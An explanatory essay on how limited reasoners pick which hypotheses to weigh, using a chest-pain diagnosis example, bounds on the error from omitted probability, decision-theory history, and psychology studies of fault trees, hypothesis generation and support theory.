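# How bounded agents decide which hypotheses to consider before acting

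## Why can no real agent consider every hypothesis?

A bounded agent is a reasoner, human or machine, with limited time, memory or computation. Every real agent is bounded, so it judges and acts on a short list of possibilities drawn from a very long one. Psychologists study how people arrive at the short list, and statisticians study how to choose which models to fit. Computer scientists study how a planning program picks the futures it will examine, and philosophers study what rationality requires of someone who never thought of the right possibility.

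A hypothesis here is a statement of how things might be, specific enough to tell what evidence or outcomes to expect if it is true. The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses an agent could in principle consider for a given question, and the considered set is the part of that space the agent is actually weighing when it judges or acts.

### A patient with chest pain

A man comes to his doctor with chest pain. She thinks of three explanations: indigestion, a strained muscle, and a tear in the aorta, the main artery leading from the heart. Such a tear can kill within hours. She gives these explanations probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. (Aortic tears are much rarer than this, but these figures keep the arithmetic simple.) These are her priors, the probabilities she holds before taking the evidence into account. The man then tells her that the pain comes and goes.

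How much that should move her depends on how likely such pain would be under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients. For a hypothesis h and evidence d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of h given the evidence d. On the right, the numerator is the prior P(h) times P(d | h), the probability of the evidence if h is true. The denominator is the sum of the same product over every hypothesis h′ in the space.

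| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of on-and-off pain if true | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigestion | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Strained muscle | 40% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Tear in the aorta | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column.

She can now send the man home or order a test. The usual standard for such a choice is expected value, the average value of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In this example, a harmless recovery at home is worth 0, and sending him home with a torn aorta is worth −1,000. If the test always finds a tear in time for surgeons to repair it, testing is worth −10 whatever the cause, because of its expense and inconvenience. Sending him home has an expected value of 0.70 × 0 + 0.28 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20. Testing is therefore the better choice, even though there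 is a 98% chance that nothing serious is wrong. If she had not thought of a tear, she would have valued sending him home at 0 and chosen that instead.

The sum in Bayes' rule runs over the whole hypothesis space, so she cannot know any posterior exactly until she has multiplied prior by likelihood for every hypothesis. She can compare two hypotheses without that sum. Indigestion is two and a half times as probable as a strained muscle whether or not she has thought of a problem with the aorta.

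### How fast the hypotheses multiply

Three rows were enough because the example assumed that exactly one thing was wrong with the man. But a person with indigestion can also have a torn aorta. Once diseases can occur together, a hypothesis has to specify whether the patient has each one, so every added disease doubles the number of hypotheses, and D diseases give 2 to the power D. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, use a toy version with four diseases of the gut and four of the chest, which gives 256 combinations. Forty diseases give about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need nearly thirteen days for forty diseases and about 36,500 years for sixty.

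The same problem arises outside medicine. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions. Those propositions have 2^50 possible combinations of true and false, about 1.1 quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot must store a probability and a value for each. It has even more possibilities to consider if it looks ahead. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each moment, a history ten moments long can unfold in 100^10, or 10^20, ways.

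An agent may not need to go through the combinations one at a time, because the world has structure. Warm weather makes both an open window and people in the street more likely, but for someone who already knows that it is warm, the open window may be no further evidence about the street. A Bayesian network is a diagram that uses this structure by recording which variables depend directly on which, so that the agent stores only those dependences. In this example, that reduces the numbers the agent must store from seven to five, and the saving grows quickly with more variables.

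This helps a great deal with storage but less with inference, the job of getting from symptoms back to diseases. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all such networks would also solve a huge family of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The reason, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, is that one can encode any satisfiability puzzle (is there some assignment of true and false that makes this formula come out true?) as a network, so that solving the network solves the puzzle. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation does not avoid the problem in general, since even computing a probability to within a fixed margin of error is NP-hard.

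These results describe the worst case, and many networks are easier. Tree-shaped networks with few direct causes per variable can be solved exactly and quickly. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomised approximation for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, which leads Huggins to identify determinism as the source of the difficulty. Exact reasoning is therefore sometimes feasible even when the hypothesis space is large. On standard assumptions, though, the theorems rule out a general method that an agent could rely on for every problem. This limit matters to an agent such as a doctor, who cannot choose how diseases cause symptoms.

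### Coming up with a hypothesis and judging it

Everything so far concerned the evaluation of hypotheses, which Bayes' rule governs. Dasgupta and colleagues separate evaluation from hypothesis generation, the process that brings hypotheses into the considered set, though each step affects the other. Bayes' rule takes the full list of hypotheses as given and doesn't describe how they are generated.

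Their example is Johannes Kepler, who began by assuming, like most astronomers of his time, that planets move in circles, and spent years trying to reconcile this with the observations. He tried several other shapes before he considered ellipses, and until then no amount of careful evaluation could have led him to favour them. They add in a footnote that Kepler had earlier tried an oval and rejected it, and realised only years later that the ellipse was mathematically equivalent to it. So the case is partly one of rejecting a good hypothesis.

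The distinction also appears in experiments. People's judgements can come close to what Bayes' rule prescribes when the experimenter supplies the hypotheses, at least for everyday matters such as how long an event will last. But people who have to come up with the hypotheses themselves produce only some of them, and their probability judgements are systematically wrong.

Shortening the list of hypotheses does not guarantee that an agent can evaluate those that remain. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) studies a decision-maker who faces only a few possible states of the world and has only a few actions. The decision-maker knows the process that produces the signal, as a regulator might know how a laboratory arrives at a test result, but lacks the likelihoods that the chest-pain table supplied. Liu proves that no efficient procedure can pick the best action after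 every possible signal unless a single action is best in every state (the proof assumes P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture about computation). The doctor's problem does not meet that exception, since sending the patient home is best for indigestion and the test is best for a tear. The result holds even with only two possible signals. Again, this is a worst case, and Liu finds that sampling works when the number of possible signals is limited and the agent may settle for a good approximation that occasionally fails.

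A hypothesis can be absent from the considered set in more than one way. A physician who trained before anatomists had described tears of the aorta could not have considered one, because the possibility was unconceived for that physician. A doctor today knows about these tears but may fail to think of one at the end of a night shift. Another doctor may think of a tear but dismiss it because a 2% probability seems too low to matter. This last case, removing a hypothesis that was already in the considered set, is called pruning.

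In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book on decisions under limited awareness, Steele and Stefánsson count both the untrained physician and the tired doctor as unaware. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The Icelanders who built their country's first hydropower plant in 1904 were unaware, in this sense, of the warming effect of burning coal, although it was one of the best reasons for their choice. Someone who compares careers on pay and prestige and forgets about health is also unaware in this sense. Steele and Stefánsson think the line between lacking a concept and being absent-minded is far from sharp when the aim is to describe a decision. That seems right, because the greenhouse effect and the health risk are equally absent from the calculation.

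The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. A checklist on the wall helps the tired doctor, but not the physician who doesn't know the diagnosis and so couldn't have listed it. Pruning differs from both cases because the agent has had the hypothesis in mind at some point and could have assigned it a probability, so a doctor who crosses off the tear knows roughly what she is giving up.

### Simon's chess player and Savage's small worlds

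The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), made these limits part of the theory of choice. Economists had assumed a decision-maker who knows the options, can put a value on every outcome and picks the best. Simon observed that the classical rules require the agent to specify every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences", and he knew of no evidence that people facing complex choices carry out the calculations. He wanted a model of a decision-maker whose computing powers resemble those of actual organisms. In his model, the organism "considers" only a subset of the available actions. The same shortage of computation limits both this set of actions and the doctor's set of hypotheses.

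Simon used chess as an example of how real agents might choose. In the middle of a game, there are about 10 to the power 24 legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon tried a procedure that looks for clearly won positions, picks a move that might lead to one, and then examines the opponent's replies. In the two positions he tested, it left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine. A move that leads to a won position against every reply is satisfactory, and a player who cares only about winning needs nothing better. But such a move may not exist, and if it does, the player may not find it with this procedure.

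*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that maximising expected value is a standard for choices and does not require anyone to calculate. Some philosophers would therefore say that the argument above attacks a demand nobody has to make. A musician who stopped to compute the expected value of each possible next note would ruin the performance, and following a habit or rule of thumb may lead to the best action with almost no effort. Agents don't need to calculate at every step, but a habit, like a calculation, can still fail if it was formed without considering a relevant hypothesis. A hospital's rule to scan every patient with sudden chest pain serves those patients well because somebody considered that the aorta might be the cause.

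The axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage are still among the main arguments for maximising expected value, but he recognised that people cannot apply the theory to all their decisions at once. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published 1954) considers taking "look before you leap" to its extreme, which would mean comparing every possible policy for the rest of one's life against every possible state of the world, then choosing one. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is so far beyond human powers, and adds that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is too much. People instead work with a "small world", a decision problem modest enough to think through.

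Savage forms a small world by ignoring distinctions between states, without leaving any state out. If each of a dozen eggs may be rotten or good, there are 2 to the power 12, or 4,096, states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can work with two states, each of which combines 2,048 of the original ones. The doctor can likewise merge indigestion and muscle strain into "harmless", with a probability of 98%. Each of her actions has the same value in both cases, so merging them does not change the expected values. Deleting the tear, however, removes a possibility altogether, which Savage allows for only in passing, for states that a person regards as virtually impossible.

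Even merging can mislead. The prizes in a small world are themselves uncertain when seen from the full one: a man who wins a convertible does not yet know whether he will get the holiday in the sun that would make it worth having. Savage takes two such prizes, g and the better one h, and asks what probability an observer would infer for an event B from the man's choices among lotteries. The answer is

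Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P is the probability in the full world and E denotes an expected value calculated there. If h's advantage over g is three times as large when B occurs as when it does not, an event with an even chance will look as if it had a probability of 75%. The man's choices can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while this happens, so consistency within a small world is no evidence that the small world was well chosen.

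Savage could not say how to choose a small world. He writes that he is "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and suspects that the selection is a matter of judgement and experience, though he takes comfort in how often people agree about it in practice. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, is less comfortable. He reads the theory as applying only where someone can work through the implications of every piece of information that might arrive, and make their opinions consistent, before any of it does. In his view, economists who apply the theory everywhere have skipped that step. Even if Binmore is too strict about where the theory applies, the axioms can be used only after somebody has drawn up the list of hypotheses. No bounded agent can list them all, so it will leave some out, and people can still disagree about how it should do so and what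 it loses as a result.

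## How far can an omitted hypothesis shift an expected value?

A doctor who doesn't consider a problem with the aorta misjudges the value of sending her patient home. The size of her error depends on how probable the omitted hypotheses are and how different the outcome would be if one of them were true.

Let δ be the omitted probability, the total probability that a full calculation would give to the hypotheses left out of the considered set. The remaining probabilities must sum to 1, so the agent divides each by 1 − δ. With the tear omitted, indigestion rises from 70% to 71.4% and muscle strain from 28% to 28.6%.

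For an action a, let C(a) be its expected value on the considered set, using these rescaled probabilities, and let O(a) be its expected value if one of the omitted hypotheses is true. The truth lies in the considered set with probability 1 − δ and outside it with probability δ, so a full calculation gives the action the value

V(a) = (1 − δ) × C(a) + δ × O(a)

The agent uses C(a) instead. Its error is therefore

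C(a) − V(a) = δ × [C(a) − O(a)]

For the doctor who forgot the tear, this gives the earlier gap between 0 and −20: 0.02 × [0 − (−1,000)] = 20.

C(a) and O(a) can differ by at most R, the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes. Omitting hypotheses with total probability δ therefore shifts the expected value by at most δ × R. On a scale from 0 to 100, omitting 2% of the probability shifts it by at most 2 points.

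The same limit applies to probabilities. If a statement counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, its expected value is its probability and R is 1, so no probability can be off by more than δ. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-$k$ Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves an exact version for the weights that a language model puts on different parts of a text. If one keeps only the k largest weights and rescales them, the total variation distance (the largest gap between the old and new probabilities of any event) equals the probability removed. The event "one of the omitted hypotheses is true" has this largest gap, because its probability falls from δ to zero.

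The δ in these formulas is the omitted probability at the moment of choice, after the evidence has come in, so it can be larger or smaller than the probability omitted at the start of the consultation. The tear had a prior probability of 10%, and the man's on-and-off pain lowered it to 2%. If he had instead described a pain nine times as likely with a tear as without one, the probability of a tear would have risen to 50%.

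### When the better action changes

An agent can get every value wrong and still choose well, as long as the best action stays on top. Suppose action A leads action B by L points on the considered set, while B leads A by M points on the omitted set. A's true lead is (1 − δ) × L − δ × M, so B is really the better action when

M > L × (1 − δ)/δ

The multiplier (1 − δ)/δ is 999 when δ is 0.1%, 99 when it is 1%, 49 when it is 2% and 9 when it is 10%, so a small omission changes the ranking only if it favours the other action very heavily.

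Omitting the hypothesis of a tear in the aorta can shift an expected value. Dividing the doctor's earlier values by ten and adding 100 puts them on a scale from 0 to 100 without affecting any choice. On that scale, testing a patient who has a tear would be worth 99, but that is too optimistic because surgeons cannot save everyone, so its value is now 90.

| Action | Value if harmless | Value if a tear | Expected value without the tear | Expected value with the tear at 2% |
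|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 100 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Test | 99 | 90 | 99 | 98.82 |

With the tear left out, sending the man home leads by 1 point. If a tear has a 2% probability, testing is better overall only if it leads by more than 49 points when he has one. It leads by 90, so testing is better by 0.82 points. Omitting the tear raised the value of sending him home by 2 points, the maximum under the bound, but raised the value of testing by only 0.18.

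The two actions are equally good when (1 − δ) × 1 = δ × 90, which gives δ = 1/91, or about 1.1%. Medical decision theorists call this calculation the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original formula, in which treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. With testing in place of treatment, B is 90 and H is 1.

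Those values are invented, but the threshold is close to one that doctors use. *Evaluation of the Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Risk Prediction Tool* (Ohle, McIsaac and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which emergency physicians said that a risk below 1% called for no further investigation of acute aortic syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes such tears. For more realistic values, *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome* (Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues, 2024) puts two-month survival for the type that needs immediate surgery at 80% with prompt treatment and 50% if doctors miss it, and the risk of cancer from the scan at 0.15%. With these values, the threshold becomes 0.5% if we count only survival and treat every such cancer as a death. Including the money and scanner time that a test uses would raise it.

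According to Thokala and colleagues' figures, about one in 980 people who come to an emergency department with chest pain not caused by injury has the syndrome. That is about 0.1%, which is below all of these thresholds. A doctor who never thought of the aorta would therefore make the right choice for most of her patients, but not for the few whose symptoms raise their probability of having the syndrome above the threshold.

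The doctor can sometimes rule out a reversal without knowing what she has omitted. M can't exceed R, so the ranking is safe whenever δ is no more than L/(L + R). On a 100-point scale, this limit is 1/101, just under 1%, for a lead of 1 point, and one sixth for a lead of 20 points. A forgotten hypothesis can easily overturn a close decision, but the resulting loss in expected value is limited. With a lead of 1 point and δ = 2%, the loss is at most 1.02 points.

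### Why a low probability is not enough

Probability alone doesn't determine which hypotheses an agent can drop. The threshold of 1/91 came from the values in the table, and different values would have produced a different threshold from the same probabilities.

Poole and Provan (2013), in *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, give the example of a faulty electrical circuit in which current is flowing although all four gates should be open. The probabilities that gates a, b, c and d have failed are 41%, 63%, 44% and 29%. If a repairer gains $1 for fixing a broken gate and loses $1 for fixing a sound one, she should fix only b and can ignore the others, even though a failure of b alone could not have let the current through. If leaving a broken gate in place also costs $10, she should fix all four gates, with the same probabilities. The probability above which a gate is worth fixing has dropped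 from 1/2 to 1/12.

An agent can also lose a hypothesis by simplifying its probabilities. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) gives the example of an operator who must judge from noisy readings whether a nuclear reactor has passed its meltdown temperature. The correct distribution has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one at dangerous temperatures. Several standard methods fit a single bell curve that largely misses the small hump, which leads the operator to leave the reactor on when shutting it down is better. A method that considers how bad each mistake would be while fitting the curve leads the operator to shut the reactor down, even though its curve looks less like the correct distribution.

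Closeness to the correct probabilities is a poor test of an approximation. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2013) proposes measuring the loss in expected utility instead. In its example, the same machine stamps two parts, and if the machine has a fault, both parts are probably defective. An agent that treats the defects as independent has seriously wrong beliefs, but it loses no expected utility if it will process each part separately.

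Suppose one machine makes two parts and has a 10% chance of a fault that ruins both. The chance that both parts are defective is then 10%, but an agent that assumes the defects are independent will put it at 1%. If the parts are a pump and its backup, that mistake could be disastrous.

### Harmless and biased omissions

Some large omissions do no harm. Suppose that the man with chest pain has a 50% chance of an incurable disease that the test cannot detect, and that both actions are worth 20 if he has it. If the only alternative is a harmless cause, sending him home is worth 60 and testing is worth 59.5. A doctor who has never heard of the disease values the two actions at 100 and 99. She is wrong by about 40 points on each, but sending him home is still the better choice. When an omitted hypothesis gives two actions the same value, M is zero, and leaving it out exaggerates the better action's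 lead but can't reverse it.

This depends on which actions are available. If someone develops a drug for the incurable disease, the man can die because of the same omission. The omission also matters when he asks how likely he is to recover, because his doctor's answer will be far too hopeful.

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, who plan under uncertainty with large sets of scenarios, have a measure that excludes harmless errors. *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* (Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei, 2021) calls it the implementation error. It is how much more a plan chosen with a reduced set of scenarios costs in the full problem than the optimal plan does. It is zero whenever the chosen plan is also optimal for the full set. Two scenarios can merge without loss if every action costs the same in both, as with indigestion and muscle strain. One scenario can also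 stand for itself and two others if, for every action, its cost is the average of theirs.

Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello (2021), in *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call a scenario effective if removing it changes the value of the best plan. A scenario could therefore be effective even if omitting it lowers every action's value equally and leaves the choice unchanged. Their planner prepares for the worst set of probabilities within some range instead of trusting a single set. A scenario can have zero probability in that worst case and still be effective, for example because the plan may already guard against it and would have been different without it.

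A very short list of scenarios can be enough if they are chosen for their effect on the decision. Werner, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, studied how to decide which power stations to commit before knowing how much wind power there will be. Their method measures how much a plan made for one scenario would lose if another occurred. It uses these losses to select a few scenarios, then adds the probability of each discarded scenario to that of the selected one whose plan would handle it best. On the larger of two networks, five scenarios out of 1,000 produced a plan that cost 0.4% more than the optimum. On the smaller network, five out of 200 came within about 2.1% of the optimum. Common methods often needed 25 or more scenarios to do as well.

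If all 1,000 scenarios were equally probable, deleting 995 of them would make δ 99.5%, and the bound would permit almost any error. So the bound can greatly overstate the error from a well-chosen list. But choosing the list this way required finding the best plan for each scenario and testing it against the other 999. Werner and colleagues cut the solver's work by a factor of 66, with almost no loss of accuracy, by first narrowing the list to 50 with a measure that takes less computation. Even this shortcut starts from a complete list of scenarios, which the forgetful doctor does not have.

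An agent that cannot examine the hypotheses it omits can misjudge which action is better, especially if those hypotheses all favour the same action. Suppose there are 100 equally probable hypotheses, of which 60 favour action A by 10 points and 40 favour action B by 10 points, so that A leads by 2 overall. If the agent omits 30 at random, it will typically lose about 18 that favour A and 12 that favour B, and A's lead will stay near 2. The ranking reverses in only about one case in 4,000. If all 30 favour A, the omitted probability is still 30%, but B appears to lead by 1.4. Even 21 omissions reverse the ranking if they all favour A.

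Random omission is this safe only when no single hypothesis accounts for much of the difference in expected value between the actions. Forgetting the tear by chance is as bad as forgetting it for any other reason.

Applying the same threshold to every hypothesis can also bias a decision. Suppose the man might have any one of five rare conditions, each with a probability of 0.4%, and each as dangerous and as treatable as the tear. A doctor who checks them one at a time against the threshold of 1/91 will dismiss all five, even though their combined probability of 2% is high enough to justify the test. Rare disasters are usually reasons for caution, so discarding them one by one makes the risky action look better than it is.

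### What the bound needs

The agent can use the bound without knowing what the omitted hypotheses are, as long as there is a limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. Without that limit, no δ above zero is small enough to guarantee a small error. This leads to puzzles such as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward but is almost certainly lying.

Even a finite limit on losses can be so high that a tiny probability matters. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) split a risk in the same way, according to whether the argument behind the risk estimate is sound or flawed. Suppose the estimated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. For a house fire, the extra risk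 would be negligible. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, it raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to about 1,000.

The agent also needs an estimate of δ, which is easiest to get when it has deliberately pruned hypotheses, because it had already given them probabilities. Barenboim, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2023), in *Data Association Aware POMDP Planning with Hypothesis Pruning Performance Guarantees*, use these probabilities to bound a robot's error by the maximum reward times the probability it has pruned, summed over successive steps when it prunes repeatedly.

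Past mistakes can provide a rough probability for hypotheses that an agent has forgotten. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as a lower bound on how often scientific arguments contain serious flaws. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In medicine, Ohle and colleagues report that health care providers miss about one in four cases of acute aortic syndrome at the first visit. With one case in every 980 patients with chest pain, this suggests that providers miss a case in roughly one of every 3,900 such patients.

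No such record could have helped the physician who trained before anyone knew of these tears. Her probabilities for the diagnoses she knew would have summed to 1, because rescaling always makes them do so, however much an agent has left out. If she had taken that sum as a sign that δ was zero, she would have concluded from the bound that her error was zero too.

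## What do people leave out when they list possibilities?

Psychologists began testing in the 1970s whether people notice when a list of possibilities looks short and hold back some probability for whatever is missing. They found that people hold back far too little.

### Why a car will not start

Engineers who assess the safety of a reactor or an aircraft often draw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied whether people can tell what is missing from such a diagram. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats the details.

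Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the whole tree, and another saw a version without the starting system, ignition system and mischief branches. Both groups were told that the named branches probably did not cover everything, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

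| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree | Full tree with the three branches deleted and the rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown | deleted |

Students who saw the shortened tree should have moved the missing 39.0% into "all other problems", raising it to 46.8%. They put it at 14.0%. The last column gives the answers of someone who, like the forgetful doctor, ignores the missing branches and rescales the rest. The students' averages are very close to those answers.

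A third group saw a tree that left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. They put "all other problems" at 22.7%. The right figure was 61.1%, and they would have said 16.7% if they had completely forgotten the missing causes. So they noticed a little of what was missing, perhaps because a flat battery is hard to forget.

The psychologists repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. When the tree omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief, the mechanics gave 21.5% to "all other problems". The answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that the figure should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because mechanics who completely forgot the missing branches would have given 9.7%. The mechanics therefore made about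 a third of the needed adjustment, while students who saw the same tree made about 4% of it. The study included only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject show less of this bias, though they still show some.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. For a safety engineer, this is a worse mistake than misjudging the share of each cause, because it makes the whole system look more reliable than it is.

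These results have several possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a faulty starter motor under "battery". Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, which would be a sensible inference rather than a bias. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three by varying the credibility of the cover story, and by separately asking people to come up with causes and to sort causes into branches. They concluded that the main explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and that confusion about the branches can add to the effect.

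Availability affects people outside the laboratory too. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the largest that could happen. They did not consider a larger flood, although the idea is easy to understand.

### How many hypotheses people come up with

The car experiments gave people a list of possibilities, but a doctor or a mechanic usually has to make one. Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma spent six years studying how people make such lists, and *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises the results.

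Thomas Mehle, a member of the group, wrote descriptions of malfunctioning cars for his dissertation, *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*. He asked expert mechanics from the university's motor pool, and students who knew something about cars, to think aloud about what might be wrong. The experts produced an average of 3.36 hypotheses per problem and the students 3.43. When Mehle pooled everyone's answers and removed the illogical ones, an average of 17.8 per problem remained, and he estimated that about 21.5 were logically possible. A typical participant therefore thought of about 19% of the pooled list, or 16% of the estimated total.

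The participants may have thought of the most likely causes and missed only obscure ones, so the omitted probability may have been lower than 84%. Mehle could not check this, but he also asked participants to estimate the probability that their own lists contained the true cause. If all their estimates had been right, the pooled list would have had a total probability of 5.04, but a total probability cannot exceed 1. So at least some participants were much too confident that they had thought of everything relevant.

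In another set of experiments, participants learned which courses an imaginary student had taken and judged what the student was majoring in. The university's 166,858 enrolment records gave the true probabilities. Most participants gave too much probability to the majors the experimenters had named and too little to the catch-all hypothesis that the major was not on the list. They did better if the experimenters first asked them to think of other majors or showed them some examples. People who had come up with the named majors themselves were even more overconfident than people who had received them from the experimenters. Gettys suggests that they had already used up most of the majors they could think of, so few came to mind when they considered what else there might be.

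If this is right, people check whether a list is complete using the same memory they used to write it. The tired doctor who forgets about the aorta when she writes her list will also forget it when she checks for omissions.

People may also stop listing hypotheses before they run out of ones they can recall. In an early experiment, Gettys and Stanley Fisher looked for a fixed level of plausibility above which people would add a new hypothesis to their set, but found none. People seemed to keep a hypothesis only if it was a close competitor to the best ones they already had, and they mostly looked for more when new evidence counted against their current set. Gettys describes this as a search for "leading contenders". It's a reasonable way to find the most probable explanation, but it can be a bad way to choose an action. The tear in the aorta was the reason to order the test, even though it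 was much less likely than the leading contenders.

Retrieving hypotheses also seems to take more effort than checking them. Each additional piece of evidence took people about 1.8 seconds when they had to think of a hypothesis that fitted, but only 0.7 seconds when they checked one they were given. They appeared to search memory with only part of the evidence and then check what they found against the rest. They reported discarding an average of 1.83 inconsistent hypotheses before finding one that fitted.

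The group found much the same with actions. Asked how to solve the university's parking problem, the typical student produced about 11 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The students' combined ideas included at least 25 that were as good. About two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was then promoting. Only 7% thought of the most highly rated idea, improving the local trolley and bus services.

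In a follow-up, the experimenters paid some students up to a dollar for each good idea, but these students did no better than those without this payment. Paying for the number of ideas instead helped somewhat. The students thought few good ideas remained, with median estimates between 2.5 and 3.

### What happens when someone names the missing possibilities

Experiments such as these led Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler to propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

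P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person finds for A as someone has described it. If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, which cannot both be true, the theory adds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of a category, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability. Suppose a doctor finds 4 units of support for "a heart problem" and 6 for "something else". She will give a heart problem a probability of 4 out of 10, or 40%. If a colleague asks instead about "a heart attack, an inflammation around the heart, or any other heart problem", she might find 3, 2 and 1 units of support for the parts. The total is now 6 units against 6, so the probability rises to 50%, although the question covers the same illnesses. If the colleague had instead named the parts of "something else", the probability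 of a heart problem would have fallen.

Under the formula, the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses always sum to 100%. But when people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, each against an unspecified "anything else", the total is usually more than 100%. This is called subadditivity, because people give the whole less probability than the sum of its parts.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested these predictions on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and asked half of the doctors for the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%.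 Doctors with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered exactly the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list.

The doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Since their probabilities had to sum to 100%, they must have given ectopic pregnancy about 19% and 15%. So doctors who saw the short list judged gastroenteritis clearly more probable than ectopic pregnancy, while those who saw the long list judged the two about equally probable. If the doctors had merely forgotten some diagnoses and rescaled the rest, the ratio between these two would have stayed the same. With only about 30 doctors in each group, some of this change may be due to chance. But it suggests that a short list can also distort comparisons between the hypotheses on it, contrary to what the formula for δ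 assumes.

Forgetting cannot explain every case. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, and the average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These sum to 164% rather than 100%. A physician judging whether a patient will live another ten years already knows that he might die sooner. Redelmeier and colleagues think that the outcome named in the question gets more attention than the others.

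Doctors could take a question about an outcome as a sign that the outcome is a real possibility, and Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute. But the Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. And when the researchers asked medical students in Toronto about the same man, one group gave him a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and another gave him a 21% chance of dying during it. The sum was 99%, which is hard to explain if being asked about an outcome is enough to inflate its probability.

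Unpacking can also change what people do. Another group of Toronto students read about a woman with lupus, an immune disease, who had a fever and a headache. All read that many diagnoses were possible. Half saw sinusitis as the only example, while the others also saw four more serious conditions. Of those who saw only sinusitis, 20% chose a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list.

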